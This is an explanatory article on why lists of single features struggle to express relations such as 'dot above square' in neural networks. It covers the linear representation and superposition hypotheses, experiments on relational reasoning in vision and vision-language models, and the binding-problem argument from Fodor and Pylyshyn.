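# Relational and compositional features in neural networks, and the limits of single-feature explanations

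## Features, directions and the dot-and-square example

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's parameters, and usually nobody knows how the finished network works. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out. Much of its work produces inventories of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Each feature has a name, such as "this text is a question" or "this image contains a dog's snout", and a strength for any given input.

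Some of what a network has to represent does not fit easily into such an inventory because it concerns arrangement. A picture of a dot on top of a square and a picture of a square on top of a dot contain the same two objects, arranged differently. A relational feature is a property that depends on how objects are related to each other, not on which objects are present. Whether neural networks can represent such features is an old question. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) traces it to the founding of the field and to a 1988 paper in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are intrinsically limited in expressing directed relations.

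### Activation vectors and features

At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers from its input, called the activation vector. A language model has one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Interpretability researchers usually picture a vector of n numbers as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. In language models, n ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands.

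Each number in the list is a neuron, and some neurons stand for one feature. Image networks, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all n numbers, written as a vector of length one. Activation vectors differ in how far they lie along it.

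The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction in the space stood for gender. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe embeddings reached a reported 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this type but less than 30% on a larger benchmark. Interventions on language models give firmer support for the idea that directions can stand for features. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened that feature, the model wrote more about the bridge.

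The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property of the input that people can interpret, and any property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. Wattenberg and Viégas prefer a looser definition, a unit of data useful for later computation, and they point out that some features may concern the network's intermediate steps or its upcoming output more than its input. For the dot-and-square example, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction.

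### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks represent features as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in its present sense. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In its usual form the hypothesis is an equation for the activation vector x:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

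Each v is the direction of one feature, and the number a in front of it is that feature's strength in the current input. Most strengths are zero because any one text or picture has only a few of the possible properties. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3), the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), and the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

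The equation combines two claims that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates: a network combines concepts by adding their vectors, and the length of a concept's vector gives its intensity. The features need not be simple functions of the input. Working out whether a picture contains a dog takes a great deal of non-linear computation, and only the last step, from the feature to the activation vector, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect this format because linear operations make up the vast majority of a network's computation, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

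The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network (a network that processes a sequence item by item) stores the position of a token in nested shells. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, has a lot of support, but Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, because anyone faced with a counterexample can reply that the feature was not one of the "some". They want each claim to specify a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of inputs, which seems right. This dispute hardly matters for the dot-and-square example, because the difficulty arises even when the equation holds exactly.

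### Reading a feature, and superposition

We can recover a feature's strength from x by taking the inner product of x with the feature's direction, v. To compute the inner product, written ⟨x, v⟩, we multiply each number in x by the matching number in v and add up the results. If all the feature directions are at right angles to one another, ⟨x, v⟩ is exactly the feature's strength.

However, a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use directions that are nearly at right angles, and so hold more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this effect in very small networks, which had to compress a set of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover them. When many features were active at once,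 a network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, networks of this type stored extra features in directions that were not all at right angles. They say it is very unclear what carries over from these toy models to real networks.

Storing features this way can distort measurements of their strength. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and another has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1. The activation vector is then (2.6, 0.8), and its inner product with (1, 0) is 2.6, although the first feature's true strength is 2. The extra 0.6 comes from the second feature and is called interference. It disappears when the second feature is absent, which is why sparsity matters so much.

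A better choice of reading vector can also reduce interference. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the vector a network adds for a feature from the vector used to read that feature, which can be different. In the example above, reading with (1, −0.75) gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct strength, because this vector is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). With more features than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors removes all interference, but the errors can be kept small. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature linearly to within a fixed error. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also prove that the k² factor is nearly unavoidable for linear reading,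 whereas a non-linear method needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so a network can store features by addition that an inner product cannot recover accurately.

### Probes, autoencoders and the parts of a transformer

In practice, researchers have to find the feature directions, and one way to look for them is with a linear probe. The researcher chooses a property, labels many inputs by whether they have it, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from the activation vectors. The classifier's weights serve as the reading vector. The choice of property matters a lot. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games, in which probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

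A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the network uses the information, which takes an intervention to test, or that the network has a separate feature for it. Olah (2023) illustrates the last point in *Distributed Representations* with an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose a network has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circles, red squares and blue circles. A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the neurons for red shapes, even though the network has no separate feature for red.

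A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that learns, without labels, to reproduce activation vectors while keeping only a few of its many internal units active at a time. Its first layer computes the strengths and its second layer holds a dictionary of directions, so the network rewrites each activation vector as a short weighted sum of directions, as in the equation above. The directions have no names at first. A common procedure for describing a direction, set out in *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), is to collect the tokens on which it is strongest, with their surrounding text, and ask a language model for a short description. Sharkey and colleagues remark that decomposing activations into single directions is reasonable only if one can treat the activations as a "bag of features" with no internal structure.

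Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two of their parts, the residual stream and the attention head. The residual stream is a running total that the model keeps for each token. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. Later layers take their input from this total, so the stream carries information between layers. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. For each token, it computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over the tokens it can draw on, and uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens' streams. It then multiplies the sum by a matrix and adds the result to the receiving token's stream. The attention pattern determines which tokens the information comes from, and separate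 matrices determine what information the head moves.

### Two scenes

In the two pictures from the beginning, scene 1 shows a dot on top of a square, and scene 2 shows a square on top of a dot. A network could use the smallest possible code for the objects, with dot = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1), and represent each scene by adding the vectors of its objects, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests.

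| | On top | Underneath | Sum of the object vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | dot | square | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) |
| Scene 2 | square | dot | (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1) |

Both scenes are represented as (1, 1), because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Interference is not the cause, since the two directions are at right angles and there is no superposition. For both scenes, the inner products exactly recover a dot of strength 1 and a square of strength 1.

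The same collision occurs with any pair of objects. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. McCoy and colleagues use the sentences "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Both sums include the vector for "chase" and are still equal, so naming the relation does not help. Today's language models handle such sentences well, so they must compute more than a plain sum of word vectors.

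Cognitive science has terms for the information that the sum leaves out. A role is a position in a structure, and a filler is whatever occupies it. In the fraction 3/7, an example from McCoy and colleagues, the fillers are 3 and 7 and the roles are numerator and denominator. In the two scenes, the fillers are the dot and the square and the roles are "on top" and "underneath". Both scenes have the same fillers and roles, so the list "dot, square, on top, underneath" describes both. They differ only in which filler goes with which role. Recording this pairing is called binding, and the question of how a network (originally, a brain) might do it is the binding problem.

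Binding also covers the link between a property and an object. Suppose the network in Olah's example had separate neurons for colours and shapes. A red circle beside a blue square would then activate "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and so would a blue circle beside a red square. The code with one neuron per combination avoids this confusion. The dot-and-square scenes could be coded the same way, with one feature for "dot on top" and an unrelated one for "square on top". McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models work this way, because a model would need to learn an independent vector for every word in every position. They favour a code that multiplies a vector for the filler by a vector for the role, so the same vector for the dot can be used in either position.

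Whichever code a network uses, it must produce different activations for scene 1 and scene 2 to describe both correctly. An explanation that reports only "dot, strength 1; square, strength 1" omits this difference, so readers can't use it to tell the scenes apart.

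## What makes a feature relational

A feature can distinguish scene 1 from scene 2 without being relational. For example, a detector for a dot in the upper half of the picture responds to scene 1 and not to scene 2, but its response doesn't depend on the square. Both a definition of relational features and the experiments that look for them in networks have to rule out cases like this.

### A definition

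In logic, a property such as "is a dot" is true or false of a single object, while a relation such as "is above" is true or false of a pair. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* defines an abstract visual relation as a predicate that a system can detect even when the objects it relates vary. A cluster of black pixels between two clusters of white pixels is a relation, but it may apply only to those colours, whereas the pattern A-B-A is abstract because A and B can be anything.

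For "above", the definition fits on one line. If h(a) and h(b) are the heights of two objects in the picture, then

above(a, b) = 1 if h(a) − h(b) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

A feature is relational if its value for a pair of objects depends only on how the two compare, and neither object determines it alone. In the height comparison, both heights are needed, and the formula does not include what the objects are. Other relations compare shapes, sizes or outlines.

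One object is above the other in both scenes, so the relation "a is above b" distinguishes them only once we fix a as the dot and b as the square. Researchers usually fix these roles by asking a question ("Is the dot above the square?") or by using the same reference object, such as a bar, in every picture.

### Three tests

Suppose the picture is 10 units high, with the dot at height 7 and the square at height 4. The difference is 3, so the dot is above the square. Three changes to the picture test whether a feature tracks this relation:

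- **Swap the objects.** The dot is now at 4 and the square at 7. The difference is −3, and above(dot, square) drops from 1 to 0. The two pictures form a swapped pair.
- **Substitute new objects.** A star replaces the dot at height 7 and a ring replaces the square at height 4. The difference is still 3, so above(star, ring) is 1.
- **Move the whole scene.** Everything slides down by 3 units. The dot is at 4 and the square at 1, and the difference is still 3.

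A feature for "above" should change in the swap test and stay the same in the other two tests. Only the relational feature in the last row behaves this way in all three.

| Candidate feature | Changes when the objects swap | Survives new objects | Survives a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-place property: "dot" | no | no | yes |
| Co-occurrence: "dot and square" | no | no | yes |
| Position detector: "dot in the upper half" | yes | no | no |
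| Fixed template: the shape of a letter i | yes | no | only if the network checks every position |
| Relation: "a above b" | yes | yes | yes |

The position detector passes the swap test because the dot drops from 7 to 4, below the middle of the picture at 5. It would have failed if both objects had been in the upper half. The template matches a dot at a fixed distance above a vertical stroke, and a swap turns the i into something like an exclamation mark, which doesn't match. Many vision networks apply the same small pattern across the whole picture, so moving the letter may not reveal a template. Raising the dot a little would, because the dot would still be above the stroke but no longer at the fixed distance. The rows for "dot" and "dot and square" are identical, but removing the square would distinguish the two features.

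A detector for a dot anywhere above a square is a harder case because it passes the swap and move tests and fails only when the objects are new. A network could have one such detector for every ordered pair of objects, but with 100 kinds of object it would need 9,900 detectors for "above" alone. So a network that handles swapped pairs of familiar objects may still have no general feature for "above". The substitution test is therefore the most informative of the three. Vision networks have also failed it most often.

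### Directed and symmetric relations

"Above", "inside" and "has more sides than" are directed relations. If a is above b, then b is not above a. "Same shape" and "next to" are symmetric, so they hold in both orders or in neither. Swapping the objects leaves a symmetric relation unchanged, so the swap test cannot distinguish it from a co-occurrence. A better test is to replace only one of the objects. If a square replaces one of two dots, a feature for "same shape" must switch off.

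Sameness is also less of a problem for the simple code in which dot = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1). Two dots add up to (2, 0), and a dot and a square add up to (1, 1), so the sum separates "same" from "different" for these two shapes. The hard part is judging sameness for shapes the network has never seen. Much of the experimental work on vision networks tests sameness, and success at it is little evidence that a network can tell a dot on a square from a square on a dot.

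### Same-different experiments in 2018

A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in a picture, and its later layers combine the results. By 2018, such networks could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) asked whether these networks could also learn relations.

Kim and colleagues' first experiment used 23 existing yes-or-no puzzles drawn with closed black curves. In one puzzle, the answer is yes if two curves are identical apart from their position. In another, it is yes if the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. For each puzzle, they trained nine networks of different depths and filter sizes on a million images and kept the best score. The networks did uniformly worse on puzzles about sameness than on puzzles about position. On the hardest puzzle,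 which involved mirror images, the best network stayed near chance, whereas people in an earlier study had needed about six examples on average to learn it.

The puzzles used different pictures, which might have explained the gap, so in the second experiment Kim and colleagues used the same pictures for both kinds of question. Each picture showed small square patterns of random pixels on a blank background. The arrangement task was to judge whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and the sameness task was to judge whether any two were identical. They trained a network from scratch ten times in each setting, on 20 million images. Every run quickly approached 100% accuracy on the arrangement task. On the sameness task, more than half of the runs never did better than chance once the picture was more than 60 pixels wide. Enlarging the patterns made no difference.

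Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters with positive weights in one region and negative weights in another. When identical patterns fall on the two regions, their contributions cancel. Such a filter works for any pattern, which would explain why the size of the patterns did not matter. But it works for only one relative position of the two patterns, and larger pictures allow many more relative positions. This is a working hypothesis based on which changes made learning harder, not on inspecting the filters.

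The near-perfect scores on the arrangement task do not show whether these networks could have told scene 1 from scene 2. The relation tested is symmetric because the line between two patterns is vertical whichever one is on top, so swapping the patterns would not change the answer.

A third experiment included a substitution test on a relation network, which compares every pair of locations in a picture. The network learned to judge sameness using objects in two shapes and six colours, with one of the twelve combinations left out. Its training accuracy rose to about 90%, but its accuracy on pictures with the missing combination stayed at chance, even though the network had seen that colour and that shape in other combinations.

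Kim and colleagues also separated the objects by hand and fed each one into its own channel of a network. That network learned sameness within 5 million examples at every picture size. This suggests that separating the objects is the hard part and comparing them afterwards is easy.

### Sameness, enclosure and polygon sides

A few years later, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* tested two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on three relations. Both had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The researchers retrained them on artificial pictures, then changed the objects in the pictures while keeping the relation the same.

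For sameness, each picture contained two blob-like outlines from a set of 20. For enclosure, each picture contained one closed outline, 22 open fragments and a red dot, and the network had to classify the dot as inside or outside the closed outline. For the third relation, each picture contained two polygons, one marked with a red dot, and the network had to classify the marked polygon as having more or fewer sides than the other. The polygons had 3 to 5 sides in training and 6, 8 or 10 in testing.

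| Relation | Network | Accuracy on pictures like those in training | Accuracy with new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different shape | AlexNet | 82.2% | 58% (new outlines), 50% (rectangles) |
| Same or different shape | ResNet-50 | 56.0% | 45% (new outlines), 50% (rectangles) |
| Dot inside or outside | AlexNet | 74.0% | 63% (wavier outlines), 65% (squares), 57% (larger outlines) |
| Dot inside or outside | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 76.7% (wavier outlines), 59.7% (squares), 60.0% (larger outlines) |
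| More or fewer sides | AlexNet | 99.7% | 50% |
| More or fewer sides | ResNet-50 | 100% | 50% |

Chance is 50% throughout. In these runs, training could change every layer. When the researchers retrained only AlexNet's last layer, the network scored 54.4% on sameness and 51.0% on enclosure, so training on photographs had not given it a usable feature for either. It reached 84.4% on the polygons, but fell to 51% on polygons with more sides.

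The polygon result shows how a network can get a perfect score without using the relation. The study speculates that the network used the corner angles, which are 60° in triangles, 90° in squares and 108° in pentagons. In training, a dot in a polygon with 108° corners always meant "more", and a dot in one with 60° corners always meant "fewer". Most of the remaining cases need only a slightly more complicated rule. The test polygons have angles of 120°, 135° and 144°, all wider than any in training, so a rule based on angles could easily give the answer "more" every time. With full retraining, the network did label every test picture "more".

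By contrast, after 150 examples with feedback, and without being told the rule, people's accuracy did not drop significantly on new objects in any of the three tasks. The groups were small (six students for two of the tasks and twelve people for the third), but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to who took part.

The researchers conclude that these networks lack the computations needed for abstract relations. Their results show that both networks failed the substitution test, but are weaker evidence about what a convolutional network could learn in principle, because the training sets had little variety (20 outlines for sameness and 2,000 pictures for enclosure).

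### Above and below without relational training

The experiments in *Spatial Relation Categorization in Infants and Deep Neural Networks* come closest to the dot-and-square example. Davidson, Orhan and Lake gave neural networks a test adapted from one for babies, who can tell a dot above a bar from a dot below it at three to four months. The networks had no training on relations.

Each trial used three pictures. The first showed a dot on one side of a bar. In the second, the dot had moved but stayed on the same side, and in the third it had moved the same distance but to the other side. A network passed the trial if its activation vector for the first picture was more similar to its vector for the second than to its vector for the third. Untrained networks scored between 0.49 and 0.58, where chance is 0.5. Two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet scored 0.88 and 0.89. When a different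 object replaced the dot in the second and third pictures, they scored 0.80 and 0.78, so they still largely distinguished the two sides. Networks trained on video from one child's head camera scored 0.99 or more in both conditions.

This test shows that training on ordinary images, without any relational task, can make a network sensitive to above and below. The test does not include swapping the dot and the bar.

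When Davidson and colleagues turned the pictures on their side, so that the relation became left and right, the same networks mostly scored at or below chance. The researchers suspected that data augmentation was the cause. Developers often augment training data by mirroring pictures at random, because a mirrored cat is still a cat, and this encourages a network to ignore the difference between left and right. Davidson and colleagues trained further networks that differed only in how their training pictures were flipped, and report that this difference explains the failure. So a network may lack a relational feature because of its training rather than its architecture.

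Results also depend on the measure. For containment (one object inside another), the similarity test performed poorly, but a linear probe decoded the relation from the same vectors with very high accuracy.

### Sameness in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them as tokens, much as a language model processes words. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) revisited sameness in these networks. In the basic task, the network had to classify whether two objects, drawn from 16 shapes and 16 colours, had the same shape and colour. In a harder task, which children under six struggle with, it had to classify whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did.

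Two pretrained transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, reached at least 97% on both tasks after further training on them. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2 had learned from unlabelled pictures. Transformers trained from scratch on a limited set of colour-shape combinations got 76.5% on the basic task and about 50% on the harder one.

Lepori and colleagues also examined how the successful networks solved the task. In roughly the first half of CLIP's layers, each object's patches drew mostly on other patches of the same object. After that, they drew on the other object in the comparison. In the early layers, the researchers could swap one object's colour without disturbing its shape, so the network stored the two separately. This resembles the hand-cut network of 2018, except that CLIP learned the separation in training.

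To test how general the comparison was, the researchers replaced the colour or shape information of both objects inside the network with artificial vectors. The comparison still worked well when the new vectors were sums of familiar ones, worked less well with blends of familiar ones, and failed with random vectors. It would have worked in every case if the relation were fully abstract, and should have failed in every case if the network had memorised particular objects.

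On the harder task, CLIP had one direction for "same" and another for "different". At layer 5, adding one of these directions to the vectors for a pair of objects reliably reversed the network's judgement of that pair. A relation can therefore be a direction in activation space like any other feature, at least when the relation is symmetric and the network stores it in the vectors for the pair it describes.

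The networks trained from scratch could learn the tasks with extra training objectives. One objective rewarded storing shape and colour separately, and another rewarded processing information first within objects and then between them. Either was enough for the basic task, and the second raised accuracy on unseen combinations of colour and shape from 76.0% to 92.3%. The harder task needed both objectives, and with them accuracy on unseen combinations was 77.4%.

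These results contradict the most pessimistic reading of the earlier experiments, at least for sameness. But both tasks were artificial, with each object placed within patch borders, and neither involved a directed relation.

### Swapped pairs in current vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text together, so researchers can test directly whether they can tell that one object is above another. Early results were poor. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) cites a 2023 benchmark on which the leading models behaved like "bag-of-words" models, insensitive to word order and poor at linking objects to their attributes. In the 2026 paper, small CLIP-type models trained on artificial one-dimensional scenes did learn left and right, even for pairs of objects they had not seen together in training,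 so the weakness was not built into this type of model.

Current models do much better on single pictures. In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that most of the models they tested score above 90 on basic spatial relations, compared with 46.8 for the older BLIP-2. But a model can score high without using the arrangement in the picture. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) notes that many spatial questions can be answered without the image. For example, if a question asks where a cup is relative to a table, a model can guess that the cup is probably on the table.

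Swapped pairs remove this shortcut, because a model that guesses from the names of the objects gives the same answer for both pictures and gets one wrong. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, ran this test on ten vision-language models. They swapped the two objects either in the picture or in the question. Either swap reverses the correct answer, and a model earned credit for a pair only if it got both answers right. On artificial scenes of two or three objects, five of the ten models made no mistakes.

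The test also exposed two language models that could not tell the relations apart. Working from written descriptions of the scenes, they got 50% of single questions right by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but scored 0% on pairs.

Photographs were harder. One version of the LLaVA model answered 88.85% of single questions correctly but only 78.31% of pairs with exchanged objects. Independent errors would produce a similar gap, since a model that is right 88.85% of the time would get both pictures right about 79% of the time. Song and colleagues, however, take such gaps as a sign of inconsistency. The stronger InternVL3.5 got 97.3% of single questions and 94.2% of pairs right on a subset of the photographs, close to the 95% of pairs that independent errors would give. There is stronger evidence of inconsistency when the models read a description instead of seeing the picture. Pixtral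 then got 77.0% of single questions right but only 54.7% of pairs, compared with the 59% that independent errors would give.

A model that gets 94% of swapped pairs right must represent the arrangement somehow and use it in its answers, but it may not compare the two positions. In a picture with one object on each side, the position of one object is enough to answer the question, so a position detector could do well. The artificial scenes with three objects are a better check, since the middle object is to the right of one neighbour and to the left of the other. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial objects sat at fixed grid positions, so the result of the move test is still largely unknown.

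Models can still make mistakes about left and right in more complex scenes. On *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark whose test questions lean towards complex cases, Claude 4.6 scored 0.76 on "left of" and 0.83 on "right of", each with more than 300 examples. It scored 0.93 on "in front of", which the benchmark's creators think is easier to guess from the words alone. "Above" and "below" had only 12 and 4 examples, too few to learn much from.

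Relations between two pictures are harder still. Deng and colleagues showed models two photographs of the same place and asked how the camera had moved from one to the other. GPT-5, the best model they tested, scored 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.91, and a conventional program that matches points between the pictures scored 0.99. Swapping the photographs reverses the correct answer, but GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models may do better.

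## The argument that a list of features cannot state a relation

Five of the vision-language models in the swapped-pair tests made no mistakes on artificial scenes, so their activations must differ between a dot on a square and a square on a dot. An explanation of those activations can still be identical for both scenes. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The explanation is a list of active features and their strengths.
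2. Each feature on the list names an object or a property, such as "dot", "square" or "black outline".
3. The two scenes of a swapped pair contain the same objects with the same properties, so the same features are active at the same strengths.
4. Therefore, the explanation is the same for both scenes.

The conclusion is the same whether a person, a language model or a program reads the list. If two scenes produce identical lists, the reader has to give the same answer to "What is on top?" both times, and one of the answers will be wrong. Adding features doesn't help if they are true of both scenes, as "two objects" and "one thing on top of another" are.

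Recording the arrangement in the strengths could distinguish scene 1 from scene 2, but it would confuse some scenes with more objects. Suppose the object on top always has strength 2 and each object underneath has strength 1. Scene 1 is then "dot 2, square 1" and scene 2 is "dot 1, square 2". Strengths add up when there are several objects of one kind, so a dot on top of two squares and a square on top of two dots would both be "dot 2, square 2".

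Lists from real networks are messier than premise 3 suggests. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined which sparse autoencoder features were active in a text before and after controlled changes to its meaning. It found preliminary evidence that changes in the set of active features do not match changes in meaning as people understand it. Two scenes may therefore get different lists in practice, but the difference helps a reader little unless some feature on the list concerns the arrangement.

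### From theories of the mind to explanations of networks

The best-known version of the argument is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. The paper compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, it writes P. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The expression "A&B" on the tape physically contains "A", but the node labelled "A&B" has no parts. Only its label does, and the network would work the same way with any other labels.

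Feature names are labels in the same sense. A researcher, or a language model used by one, assigns them from outside the network, and a name such as "dot on top of a square" has parts even if the feature has none.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the argument to modern networks. In their example, the list "red, green, apple, pear" fits both a red apple with a green pear and a green apple with a red pear. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called this the "superposition catastrophe", where superposition means only that the representations of several objects overlap, not that a network has more features than dimensions. Greff and colleagues traced a simple form of the problem to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. They blamed it for much of networks' difficulty with unfamiliar combinations of familiar things,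 and they proposed ways to build networks that represent objects separately.

The information missing from such a list can be measured. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines the binding information in a representation as the mutual information between the representation and the objects in the scene, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about which objects are present. Here a red apple and a green apple count as different objects. Another version of the definition counts only the information beyond what the features explain. If a picture is equally likely to show either pair of fruit, learning which pair it shows provides one bit of information, none of which is in the four-feature list.

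Wattenberg and Viégas brought the argument to interpretability in 2024. They grant that "duck" plus "capybara" is a reasonable code for a picture of both animals, since a sum works well as a union of two sets of features, but it can't record which animal is perched on the other. They point out that most computer programs use data structures far more intricate than sets, and that programs which treat memory as plain bits or bytes, such as those in assembly language, are notoriously hard to read. A list of features might make a network hard to read in the same way. They describe their arguments about the consequences for feature-finding methods as conjectural, but a sum definitely can't record order, because addition gives the same result in either order.

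### One feature for each whole relation

One objection is that premise 2 is too narrow. A network could have one feature for "dot on square" and another for "square on dot". Scenes 1 and 2 would then activate different features, so their lists would differ.

As with the detectors for a dot anywhere above a square, the network needs one feature for every ordered pair of different kinds of object. With 1,000 kinds, this relation requires 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 features, and ten relations would require almost ten million.

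A shortage of dimensions is not the main difficulty. Under Garg and colleagues' logarithmic bound, 999,000 features need only about twice the dimensions that suffice for 1,000, if the same number of features are active at once.

Learning is harder because, if the features are independent of one another, a network that has learned "dot on square" still has to learn "dot on triangle" from other examples. A new kind of object, say a star, adds 2,000 features, since the star can be on top of or underneath each of the other 1,000 kinds. Researchers would have a similar problem finding the features. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a network that combines two objects by multiplying their vectors, which turns m features into m² potential ones, and note that finding each one might take far more data.

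The list also doesn't show that its features share parts. If we replaced the names with serial numbers, scene 1 might activate feature 41,207 and scene 2 feature 88,310. The network would be unchanged and the list would still distinguish the scenes. But a reader could no longer tell that both features concern a dot, or that one is the reverse of the other, because that information came from the words in the names. Greff and colleagues describe a related difficulty for the network itself. Objects are hard to compare when each has its own specific features, because those features have no common format.

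Whether a network's representations have shared parts is an empirical question. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with 10 names and 10 predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. One speaker has learned the meanings of the 20 words, while another has learned 100 separate rules, one for each sentence. They agree about every sentence. To tell them apart, Evans proposed teaching them a sentence with a new name, such as "z is F", and then seeing whether they understand "z is G", which is another form of the substitution test.

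Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They call this property systematicity. It would be a mystery, they say, if each thought were a separate unit that could be learned without the others, like an entry in a phrase book. They also expect most animals to be systematic, so that an animal able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse.

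Artificial networks don't always pass this kind of test. The relation network in Kim and colleagues' experiments, for example, failed on a combination of colour and shape that was missing from its training. A long list of unrelated features would correctly explain a network that had learned each pair separately, but it would leave out why another network can handle new pairs.

Using a feature for each whole relation also has problems when relations are themselves related. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" with "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". A list with a feature for each fact and one for "because" is the same for both sentences. In pictures, one tower might stand to the left of another. If there are 999,000 possible two-object towers, a separate feature for each ordered pair of different towers would require about 998 billion features.

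### One feature for each role and filler

Features such as "dot on top" and "square underneath" keep the total much smaller, because each kind of object needs only one feature per role. With two roles, 1,000 kinds of object need 2,000 features. Scene 1 gives the list "dot on top, square underneath", and scene 2 gives "square on top, dot underneath". Anyone who can read the names can tell which scene is which, so this objection succeeds for pictures of a single pair.

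It fails when there are two pairs. Picture A shows a dot on a square and, beside it, a triangle on a circle. Picture B shows a dot on a circle and a triangle on a square. Both pictures give the same list:

- dot on top
- triangle on top
- square underneath
- circle underneath

Nothing on the list connects the dot with the object under it. If 2k different objects form k towers of two, there are k! (k × (k − 1) × … × 1) ways to match the upper objects with the lower ones, and all of them give the same list. That is 6 matchings for three towers and 120 for five.

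| Features on the list | Number for 1,000 kinds of object | Extra features for one new kind | Distinguishes scenes 1 and 2 | Distinguishes pictures A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: "dot" | 1,000 | 1 | no | no |
| Role-filler pairs: "dot on top" | 2,000 | 2 | yes | no |
| Whole relations: "dot on square" | 999,000 | 2,000 | yes | yes |

The lists in the last row differ only because "on" means that one object rests on the other. If the features only compared heights, the dot would be above both the square and the circle in both pictures, and the lists would match again.

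Fodor and Pylyshyn had found the same problem in sentences. Some connectionists had suggested representing the thought that John loves Mary as a set of three features, "John-subject", "loves" and "Mary-object". The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally then has the same six features as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. This is because "Mary-object" does not specify whether Mary is the object of the loving or the hating.

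More specific roles would solve this. John could have a feature for being the one who loves Mary, separate from the feature for being the one who loves Sally. But then the number of features approaches the number of sentences in the language, which Fodor and Pylyshyn call a "grotesque explosion of primitives". They cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

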